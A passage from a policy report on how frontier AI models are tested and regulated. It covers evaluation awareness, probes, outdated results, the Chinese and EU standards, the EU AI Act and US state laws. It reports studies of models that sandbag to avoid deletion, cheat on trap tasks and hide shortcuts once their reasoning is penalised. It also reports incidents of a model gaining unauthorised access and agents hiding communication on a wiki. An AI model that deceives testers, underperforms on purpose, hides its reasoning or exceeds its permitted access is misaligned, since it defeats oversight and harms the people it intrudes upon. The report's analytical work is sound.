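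Traces of the original author also complicate the use of real conversations as tests. Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, and these traces still affected whether the conversation looked like a test. More realistic tests are probably harder to recognise, but there is little evidence yet that anyone can make them indistinguishable from real use.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

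In these experiments, researchers asked models directly whether a transcript came from a test. A model that can answer correctly when asked might never consider whether it is being tested while it works, or might consider it and act no differently. Recognizing a test makes the result misleading only if it changes what the model does.

In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, put OpenAI's o3 into situations that reward dishonesty, such as an impossible programming task, and recorded its actions and written reasoning. Sometimes o3 wrote that the situation looked like a test, and this affected how often it misbehaved. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that during one stretch of training aimed purely at ability, the share of such situations that the model identified as tests of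 its conduct rose from 2% to 20.6%, although nobody had trained it on tests of that kind. The awareness seems to have been a by-product of making the model more capable, which suggests that developers will find it hard to avoid.

Recognizing a test did not reliably make the model behave better. In many of the situations, it misbehaved as often at the end of this training as at the start, although it wrote about graders and monitoring much more. A model may even behave worse in a test if it treats the simulation as having no consequences. Testers therefore cannot correct for awareness by marking down every good result by a fixed amount.

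A related worry is that a model will deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, as has happened in experiments. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a chemistry test in the OpenAI and Apollo work that came with a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model o3 worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing set. In a similar test that gave the model no goal of its own, the released version of o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of samples. Such tests give the model a reason to fail, so they show that underperformance is possible but not how common it is in ordinary testing. Extra training on the task, which testers already use to draw out a model's abilities, is a plausible remedy, but it requires the developer's cooperation.

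The newest results are in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher peralice. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it into cheating, but in only 7% when an added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Across a wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But it also exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap, so its low rate on traps may partly reflect an ability to spot them. This was a couple of days' work on a few tasks, and peralice calls it very tentative.

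Anthropic's own audit supports this. Using tools that read the model's internal workings, the company found that recognising a test shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. The objection seems right, because the 43% would matter little if the model merely took more care over its wording, but if it refrained from sabotage, the audit would have missed the behaviour it was meant to detect.

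Testers can measure the effect by running each test twice, with and without the signs that it is a test, and publishing the difference. This takes little extra work, and peralice's result shows that it can reveal a large effect. A small difference is less informative, because the model may have recognised the test both times from signs the testers overlooked. If the problem is severe enough, testers can also decline to give a verdict. One outside evaluator did so because an Anthropic model so often stated that it was being tested.

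### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many of these findings rely on models writing out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that a second model could catch far more cheating when it read this reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. The obvious next step is to penalise a model in training whenever its reasoning mentions a forbidden shortcut, which Google did by accident and then studied.

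Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any model the company released, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

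A tester who had searched only the reasoning would have reported a great improvement while the model was cheating more. This was one small run at one company, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. But it gives testers a good reason to check the work itself as well as the reasoning, and to ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the case as an example of why Google does not penalise that content.

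Without that information, a clean transcript is ambiguous. In one of the o3 tests, which tempted the model to falsify a log, reasoning about graders and oversight appeared in 54.9% of samples at the end of the ability training and 2.7% at release. Over the same period, falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have stopped writing down its guesses about what the graders wanted. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell which. A model can often recognise a test without saying so. In AISI's tests, O'Brien recounts, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests correctly 80% of the time but mentioned it in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%.

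### Looking inside the model

If the text is unreliable, testers can try to examine the calculations that produce it. They usually use a probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activity to separate one kind of input from another. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau applied probes to six open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). In every model, a probe on at least one layer of the network distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. In the two models with copies saved at different stages of training, probes could already make the distinction before any post-training.

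Researchers can add or remove the pattern a probe finds while the model is running. Several teams have shown that suppressing signs of test awareness like this changes how a model behaves on safety tests. Testers can therefore check directly whether a model behaves well only when the pattern is present, in which case it has not really passed.

This is promising but far from routine. The six models were much smaller than frontier models, and for some of them the probes did worse than chance at several layers. Strong interventions can also damage a model so badly that it returns empty answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that methods for explaining how a model works depend on major simplifying assumptions and can mislead if used carelessly. Outsiders also need white-box access, the ability to examine a model's internals as well as its answers, and only the developer can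 grant this for closed models. For now, evidence from inside a model can cast doubt on a passed test more easily than it can confirm the result.

### How results go out of date

Even a sound result describes one version of a model, with particular tools, on a particular date. On 9 November, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, but the observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early version of the model. By the time they appeared, seven weeks later, METR had finished a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic using much more internal information, and it referred readers to that instead.

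Further training is the most obvious reason a test result goes out of date, because it changes the model's weights. But a model can also gain abilities while its weights stay the same. Developers increasingly improve performance by letting a model use more computing power on each answer, and a better scaffold or a new tool can have a similar effect. A model that could not complete a hacking task on a modest budget may complete it a year later, when the same money buys more attempts.

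Testing methods also improve, and a new test may reveal something about a model that earlier tests missed. CoTControl, a newer benchmark, measures how far a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on it than all other current models, according to Cheng. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark did not yet exist. A model with that ability could be harder to monitor through its reasoning, so the finding affects how far its earlier test results can be trusted.

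Once test questions are published, later models may be trained on the answers, because websites copy them and developers collect those websites as training data. If a model can solve 60% of a set of questions unaided but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, it will score 68%. On a test of dangerous ability, this errs on the side of caution by making the model look more dangerous than it is. On a test of safeguards, it makes the model look safer than it is, since a model may refuse the well-known harmful prompts and comply with new ones. Testers can keep questions private or write new ones for each round, but outsiders then find it harder to check the test.

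The usual remedy for outdated test results is to test again, both at fixed intervals and whenever the developer retrains the model or gives it important new tools. The case for retesting is strong, but there is little evidence on how often it is needed, so any interval written into a rule will be partly a guess. Retesting also doesn't stop models from recognising that they are being tested, and a model that recognises a test once will probably recognise it again.

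### Evidence from real use

Monitoring after release avoids several of these difficulties because the sample is very large and the cases are real. A failure that happens once in 100,000 requests would take 300,000 trials to rule out beforehand, but may turn up within hours on a busy service. OpenAI has searched samples of real traffic for reasoning about grading or oversight, had people check the flagged cases, and confirmed it in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. Such a search finds only reasoning that the model writes down and the filter picks up.

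Incident reports, which some laws now require, can also correct an earlier judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which sets out the company's test results for those models, raises its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions from "very low" to "low". Anthropic made the change because recent disclosures about how models had behaved during hacking evaluations left it less certain. The incidents showed that the earlier confidence was too high, which another round of passed tests could not have done.

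O'Brien cites a review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that found broad agreement on the need to monitor models after release but few validated ways to do it. Monitoring also detects problems only after they occur. That is acceptable for bad medical advice that a developer can quickly correct, but much less so for help with a weapon. Monitoring hardly works for open-weight models, so nearly all the assurance about them has to come from tests before release, despite the weaknesses of those tests.

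## What would a safety standard for AI say, and who writes it?

AISI, METR and OpenAI each decide for themselves how many attempts a model gets, how large its budget is and which score would be worrying. A law that only requires "testing" leaves those choices to whoever runs the test. Legislators seldom want to put these details in a statute, so they tend to leave them to a technical standard. How many of the details a standard specifies depends on what kind of standard it is.

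A management standard sets out the procedures a company must have. A performance standard sets a result the model must reach. A measurement standard specifies how to run a test, so that two people testing the same model should get roughly the same answer.

Europe's EN 18286 is a management standard. It sets requirements for the "definition, implementation and maintenance of a quality management system", according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. China's standard for generative AI, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), contains the other two kinds of clause, a performance requirement and a measurement method. Clause 5.2 requires that "not less than 90 percent" of a model's sampled output be free of listed risks. An appendix gives the measurement method, in which testers "randomly select no fewer than 1,000 test questions" from a bank and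 check the answers. Without this method, a developer could reach 90% by asking ten easy questions. The threshold is also necessary because the score would otherwise have no consequences.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI. An accredited certification body audits the company in two stages. In the first, which typically takes a day or two, auditors read the company's policies and look at the design of its management system. In the second, which takes about one to three weeks, they interview staff and observe whether people follow those policies, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 lessons learned from auditing and implementing the framework*. The certificate lasts three years, with a lighter audit every year, according to the same industry group's *What to Expect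 in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

Suppose a developer's policy requires staff to test each new model for dangerous abilities and a named manager to sign the result. An auditor can check that the test reports exist, that the manager signed them and that staff know the procedure. The auditor does not have to run the model. If the policy calls for ten attempts at an easy task, and staff made ten attempts, the records will comply with the policy. The developer may also release several models before the certificate expires, including some it had not begun to train when the auditors visited.

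The certificate is still useful evidence that the company has someone responsible for risk and keeps records. Without those records, an outside investigator would have little to examine. But the certificate is evidence about the company rather than about any particular model.

The European Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 could not satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. It found basic differences in the aims of the two management systems and in what they mean by "risk". ISO standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, whereas the act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* similarly contrasts a standard about organisational practices with a law about the safety of individual systems.

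### China's pass marks

China's standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but it supports the filing procedure that Chinese services must go through. It grew out of a technical document with much the same numbers, TC260-003, which TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) sets out. (TC260 is the state standards committee for cybersecurity.)

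Both texts list 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful content in sensitive services such as medical information. The service provider builds banks of questions and samples from them.

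| What testers check | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers contain none of the 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model refuses what it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers what it should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
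| Training data contain no illegal or "unhealthy" content | No bank | 4,000 items by hand and 10% of the data by software | At least 96% acceptable by hand, 98% by software |

The bank of questions that a model should answer covers China's political system, history and heroes, as well as gender, age and health, so a developer cannot pass by training the model to refuse every sensitive subject. The 2025 text is less strict about refusals than its predecessor, TC260-003, which included the 95% and 5% marks among its requirements. Those marks now appear only in an appendix labelled "for reference", while the 90% mark is still in the main text.

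A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to test against a 90% pass mark. A model whose true rate was 88% would pass by luck less than one time in thirty. But the score averages across very different risks. The question bank can have as few as 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk. If it has that few and 2,000 questions in total, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 on each. A model could then give a bad answer to every question about terrorism, ethnic hatred and violence and still pass with about 92.5% if all its other answers were acceptable.

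Averages of this kind suit harms that are tolerable in small numbers, but not frontier risks, where one good answer about a nerve agent could be enough to cause serious harm. None of the 31 risks is specifically about help with weapons, though testers could probably count it as a danger to national security or to health. TC260-003 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans or copy itself, and to its use for writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But it attached no test or number to any of these dangers, and the requirements in the 2025 standard omit the passage. The tests also score content, so they reveal little about what a model can do when it works for many hours with a command line.

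Another weakness is the provider's role in writing the questions, because two companies that both score 93% may have faced question banks of quite different difficulty. TC260-003 also let a provider carry out the whole assessment itself, as long as the people responsible signed the report. The Standardization Administration of China suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then retest it. That is sensible engineering, but the score will overstate the model's safety unless the developer keeps those questions out of the official test, as METR does with its practice tasks.

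The requirement that providers update their question banks at least once a month is worth copying. The standard fixes the size and coverage of the test while the questions change. This partly solves the problem of tests going out of date, but it makes this year's score harder to compare with last year's.

### How a European harmonised standard is made

The European Union's procedure is slower and gives standards more legal force. CEN and CENELEC are private European bodies whose members are the national standards organisations. In 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. In May 2023, before the AI Act became law, the Commission formally asked them for standards to support it. The Commission revised the request in 2025.

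The committee's draft goes out for public enquiry, when national members and other interested parties can comment, and a formal vote normally follows. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, after CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, the Commission checks whether it properly reflects the law and, if so, cites it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Only the citation gives the standard legal effect. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. Companies may choose another method, but they must then show compliance without that presumption. If the European Parliament or a member state objects after citation, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

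The presumption is narrow, because EN 18286 helps a company show that it meets Article 17 on quality management, but not that its system is accurate or secure against attack. The standards the Commission requested are for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Frontier models themselves fall under other articles of the act, which a code of practice explains in more detail. Even a complete set of the requested standards would therefore set no limit on a model's ability to help with a weapon.

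The set of standards is far from complete. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out the emergency measures that CEN and CENELEC took that October to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well at the enquiry stage could skip the formal vote, in which case comments made during the enquiry would have to wait for the next version.

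EN 18286 was the first standard to complete the process. The draft went to enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The citation came almost three and a half years after the Commission's request. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which seems overstated for a management standard that covers one article of the Act.

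The others are further behind. The draft risk management standard reached the enquiry stage only in May 2026 (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026). Catalogue entries forecast publication of the cybersecurity standard in January 2027 (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*) and of the logging standard in May 2027 (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*), so both will miss the target. Meanwhile, the EU has postponed the duties that the standards were meant to support, through an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

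### The dispute over who should write them

A citation can give a committee's text nearly the force of law, so it matters who sits on the committee. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), by a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, drew on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting. It argues that experts from technology companies dominate the work behind closed doors, while civil society and independent experts are outnumbered and short of money. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. When she opened an inquiry, she noted that the committee would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about fundamental rights as well as settle technical matters (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*).

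The European Commission replied that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes highly technical people with industry experience, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. It also disputed the numbers, citing a questionnaire the committee launched in March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. But the Commission holds no official statistics, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Outsiders cannot tell whether the "independents" include consultants who work for technology companies, so the campaigners want consultants to name their clients.

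Influence also depends on who can afford to attend for years, so counting participants would not be enough to measure it. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, but the EU grants that help pay for them must cover all its work on standards, not only AI. Those grants average €1.37 million a year, which a large developer could spend on a handful of engineers.

The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but she suggested ways to make the process more open (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The charge of capture therefore remains unproven, partly because the process is too closed for anyone to prove or refute it.

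Companies can still help write a safety standard when a government is in charge. China's standard came from a state committee, but 23 of the 41 organisations that drafted it were companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek. A research institute of the Ministry of Public Security also took part. The standard's list of risks shows how a government can use a "safety" standard to control political speech.

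Independent scientists have no product to sell and no government to protect. AISI and METR have built some of the most demanding tests in use, which weakens the argument that only developers know enough to write a testing method. But outside testers still need developers' help to switch off a model's refusals or learn how it was trained, so a method written entirely without developers would probably miss ways to bring out a model's full capabilities.

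Expertise is a fairly strong reason to let technical experts decide how to run a test, but a weak reason to let them decide how much danger the public should accept. Knowing how often a filter fails, for example, does not give an engineer special authority to set the acceptable failure rate. It would make sense for legislators or a regulator to set the acceptable level of risk and for a mixed committee to write the test method, with every member's employer and clients on public record. Independent laboratories could then try the method on real models before it became mandatory.

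### Is the science ready for numerical limits?

To set a useful limit, a regulator needs a quantity that different testers can measure consistently and some idea of how it relates to harm. Hacking tests come closest to consistent measurement, because a model either takes over a simulated network or does not. But nobody has shown how a success rate on AISI's Zero Energy relates to break-ins at real companies. In biology, a trial that measures how much a model helps novices may need hundreds of participants. Tests of a model's own conduct are the least suitable, because a hint that it is being tested can sharply change how often the model cheats, and a regulator would have to decide which rate counts.

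A rule might let a developer release a model only if the model fails all of 20 attempts at a particular simulated network. A model that met this rule could still have a true success rate of almost 14%. The rule would also become outdated quickly. Frontier models went from failing Zero Energy to solving it every time within about four months. EN 18286 took more than eight months to go from enquiry to adoption, and at the rate METR measured, time horizons would grow about fivefold in that time.

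So the science can support numbers as triggers for further action, but not yet a number below which a frontier model counts as safe. A rule might require stronger safeguards or a deeper investigation as soon as a model completes a given network even once in 20 attempts. Regulators could set such a trigger well below the level they fear, because false reassurance could do far more harm than a false alarm, which would take some of the developer's time and money.

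Measurement standards look feasible now, and they would improve any limits set later. Such a standard could require the best current testing practices, including a minimum number of attempts per task and paired runs with and without signs that the model is being tested. Experts could agree on these requirements even if they disagree about how dangerous the models are. The standard would specify the procedure but not the tasks, so testing bodies could replace the tasks every few months without revising it.

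## What do existing laws require before release?

The laws now in force differ in what they require of developers. The European Union requires developers of the largest models to test them, but does not specify how many attempts a model gets or what score would be too high. California requires developers to publish their own safety policies and follow them, and Illinois also requires an outside audit. None of these laws requires official approval before launch. China requires approval for services the public will use, though its tests mainly check for forbidden content.

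### Which models the laws cover

Legislators needed a dividing line that they could apply before anyone had tested a model, and in Europe and the United States they chose the amount of computation used in training. Engineers estimate it with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Then working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per parameter.

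Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", so the presumption applies to this model. California's law has a threshold of 10^26, which a model of this size would reach only if it were trained on about 42 trillion tokens.

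The EU also has a lower threshold. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations. Its provider must then draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens just exceeds this threshold.

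Computation measures the effort that went into a model, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. Many models activate just part of the network for each token, and only that part counts in the formula. If the model in the example used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters at a time, its total would fall to 3.6 × 10^24, below both thresholds. Training methods also improve, and if the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could match a 10^26 model within three and a half years while staying under 10^25. A small model can also gain some of a larger model's ability by learning from its answers, which takes far less computation. A specialised biology model may be more useful to someone making a weapon than a much bigger general one. The figure also doesn't reflect a model's safeguards or whether anyone can download its weights.

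A test of ability would be a better guide to danger than the amount of computation used in training, but a law first has to specify who must run the test. Developers can easily calculate computation, and they know the rough figure before training begins. A computation threshold is a reasonable way to decide who must test if officials can change the threshold and add dangerous models that fall below it. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to designate models below the threshold, and lets a provider argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk. The Commission lists the act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations as under review. California's technology department must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions in the state's law.

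### What Europe requires of the developer

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* gives providers of systemic-risk models four duties. They must evaluate the model, which includes attacking it as an adversary would and documenting the results. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that stem from the model's development. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these models. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on from intruders. In addition, providers must meet the documentation duties that apply to all general-purpose models and notify the Commission that they have a systemic-risk model.

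Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", so the duty becomes stricter as methods improve. If careful testers give a model 100 million tokens for each attempt at a hacking task, a developer that allows only one million will struggle to defend its result. But the article does not set a pass mark, require the tester to be independent, or define what level of risk is too high.

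A Code of Practice fills in much of this. Independent experts drew it up in a process the Commission organised, and the Commission and member states have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance. Signing is voluntary. Its safety and security chapter turns the four duties into a sequence that resembles the testing described earlier:

1. The developer writes a safety framework that defines levels of risk and says in advance which of them it will accept.
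2. For each model it identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattack, and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model for those risks, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and applies safeguards.
4. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.
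5. It sends the AI Office a model report with its reasoning and results, normally by the time the model goes on the market.
6. After release it keeps monitoring, updates the report, and reports serious incidents within set times. The limits run from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

The fourth step comes close to a duty to hold back a dangerous model. But the developer sets the acceptable level of risk and judges its own evidence against it. The AI Office receives the report, and the developer does not need its approval to launch the model.

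The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. A signatory has to justify relying on either exception. The second may matter a good deal, because few organisations can test a frontier model well. Even with these exceptions, the code goes further than the act.

Most of the leading Western developers have signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that do not sign still have the same legal duties. They have to show the Commission another adequate way of meeting those duties and can expect more questions, according to the Commission's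 guidelines as explained in Christoph (2026), *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

### What the Commission can do

The model duties have applied since August 2025 but became enforceable only on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's powers began. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The law firm adds that the AI Office prefers to start with informal technical discussions and to use its formal powers if those discussions do not resolve its concerns.

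Those powers escalate, starting with demands for documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets it request source code and access to the model through an API or other technical means. Draft procedural rules would also let it inspect a model's weights and the computers that host it, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. That would give the Commission white-box access, which outside testers rarely get. Before ordering any changes, it can open a structured dialogue and make any commitments the company offers legally binding. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk or, in serious cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

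The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies when turnover is above €500 million. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer risks the same maximum for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model as for breaking the safety rules. This is sensible because a company with a bad test result would otherwise be better off hiding it. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its side before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

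The amending law of July 2026 postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It did not change the dates for the duties on frontier models.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, had found the office's approach very cooperative until then. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) counts more than 30 recipients, mostly companies not yet in informal contact with the office.

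The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about specific incidents after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. In OpenAI's July accident, Hugging Face, a host for AI models, was hacked. In the other incident, a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, disclosed the requests in October and said that the questions concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays these details from Euronews.

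It is unclear whether the act covers such cases, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, yet Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from development. The two provisions could be reconciled if the duties begin when a model reaches the market but also cover its earlier development. The Commission could then question a developer about a laboratory accident only if the developer later put the model on the market. A stricter reading of the exemption would leave internal testing outside the act, even though several of the worst known incidents happened during such testing. If the Commission seeks penalties, a court may have to decide which reading applies.

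The incident-reporting rule has also had an early test. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from the company. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report arrived. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the public confirmation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the company met the duty to report without undue delay. A deadline in days is much easier to check, provided the regulator publishes when the reporting period began and when the report arrived.

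On 11 September Regnier said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, but the only power it is reported to have used so far is its mildest, requesting information. By 11 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had obtained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

A shortage of qualified staff may limit enforcement more than the law does. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 people in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes an expansion by another 38, but Soares says this still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a campaigner Soares interviewed, argued that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Thorough evaluations take so long that it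 would be hard for the office to cover more.

### Three American state laws

The American laws rely on publication. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus, in the laws of California, New York and Illinois and in several state bills, on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has two tiers of duties. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, is a "frontier developer" and must publish the transparency report described earlier. The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with few sales could therefore train an extremely capable model without having to publish a safety framework.

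In the framework, the company has to explain how it decides which abilities would be dangerous, how it assesses models for them and what safeguards it applies. It must also explain how it reviews this evidence before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it uses outside assessors. In the report on each new model, a large developer summarises its risk assessments and their results and says how far outsiders took part.

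A large developer can hardly comply with SB 53 without doing some kind of assessment, but the law does not prescribe a test. The developer chooses the tasks, the number of attempts and the level that counts as dangerous. The law also does not require an outside check, and a company that used no independent evaluators seems to comply if it discloses that.

These choices do gain legal force once the company publishes them. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. A company that promises to have outsiders attack its safeguards before every launch, then skips this to meet a deadline, has broken the law. But a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one, so the penalty gives companies a reason to promise less. California's fine is also small for a large company. A company with $20 billion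 in revenue would risk $1 million for a violation there, or 0.005% of its revenue, compared with up to $600 million for one in the EU. Such a company probably worries more about embarrassment and questions from investors and customers than about California's fine.

SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a mass-casualty weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority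 within 24 hours.

The definition of such an incident is narrow. If a break-in by a model injures nobody and does less than catastrophic damage, it counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could fall outside this definition. However, large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models internally, by default every three months. These summaries give California some information about models before release, when it is unclear how far the EU act applies.

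Amendments in 2026 brought New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closer to California's law. It uses the same computation and revenue thresholds and also requires developers to publish a framework. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, a shorter deadline than California's. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks and insurers. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to send developers' confidential safety reports securely to other states, which would save those states from collecting the same documents again.

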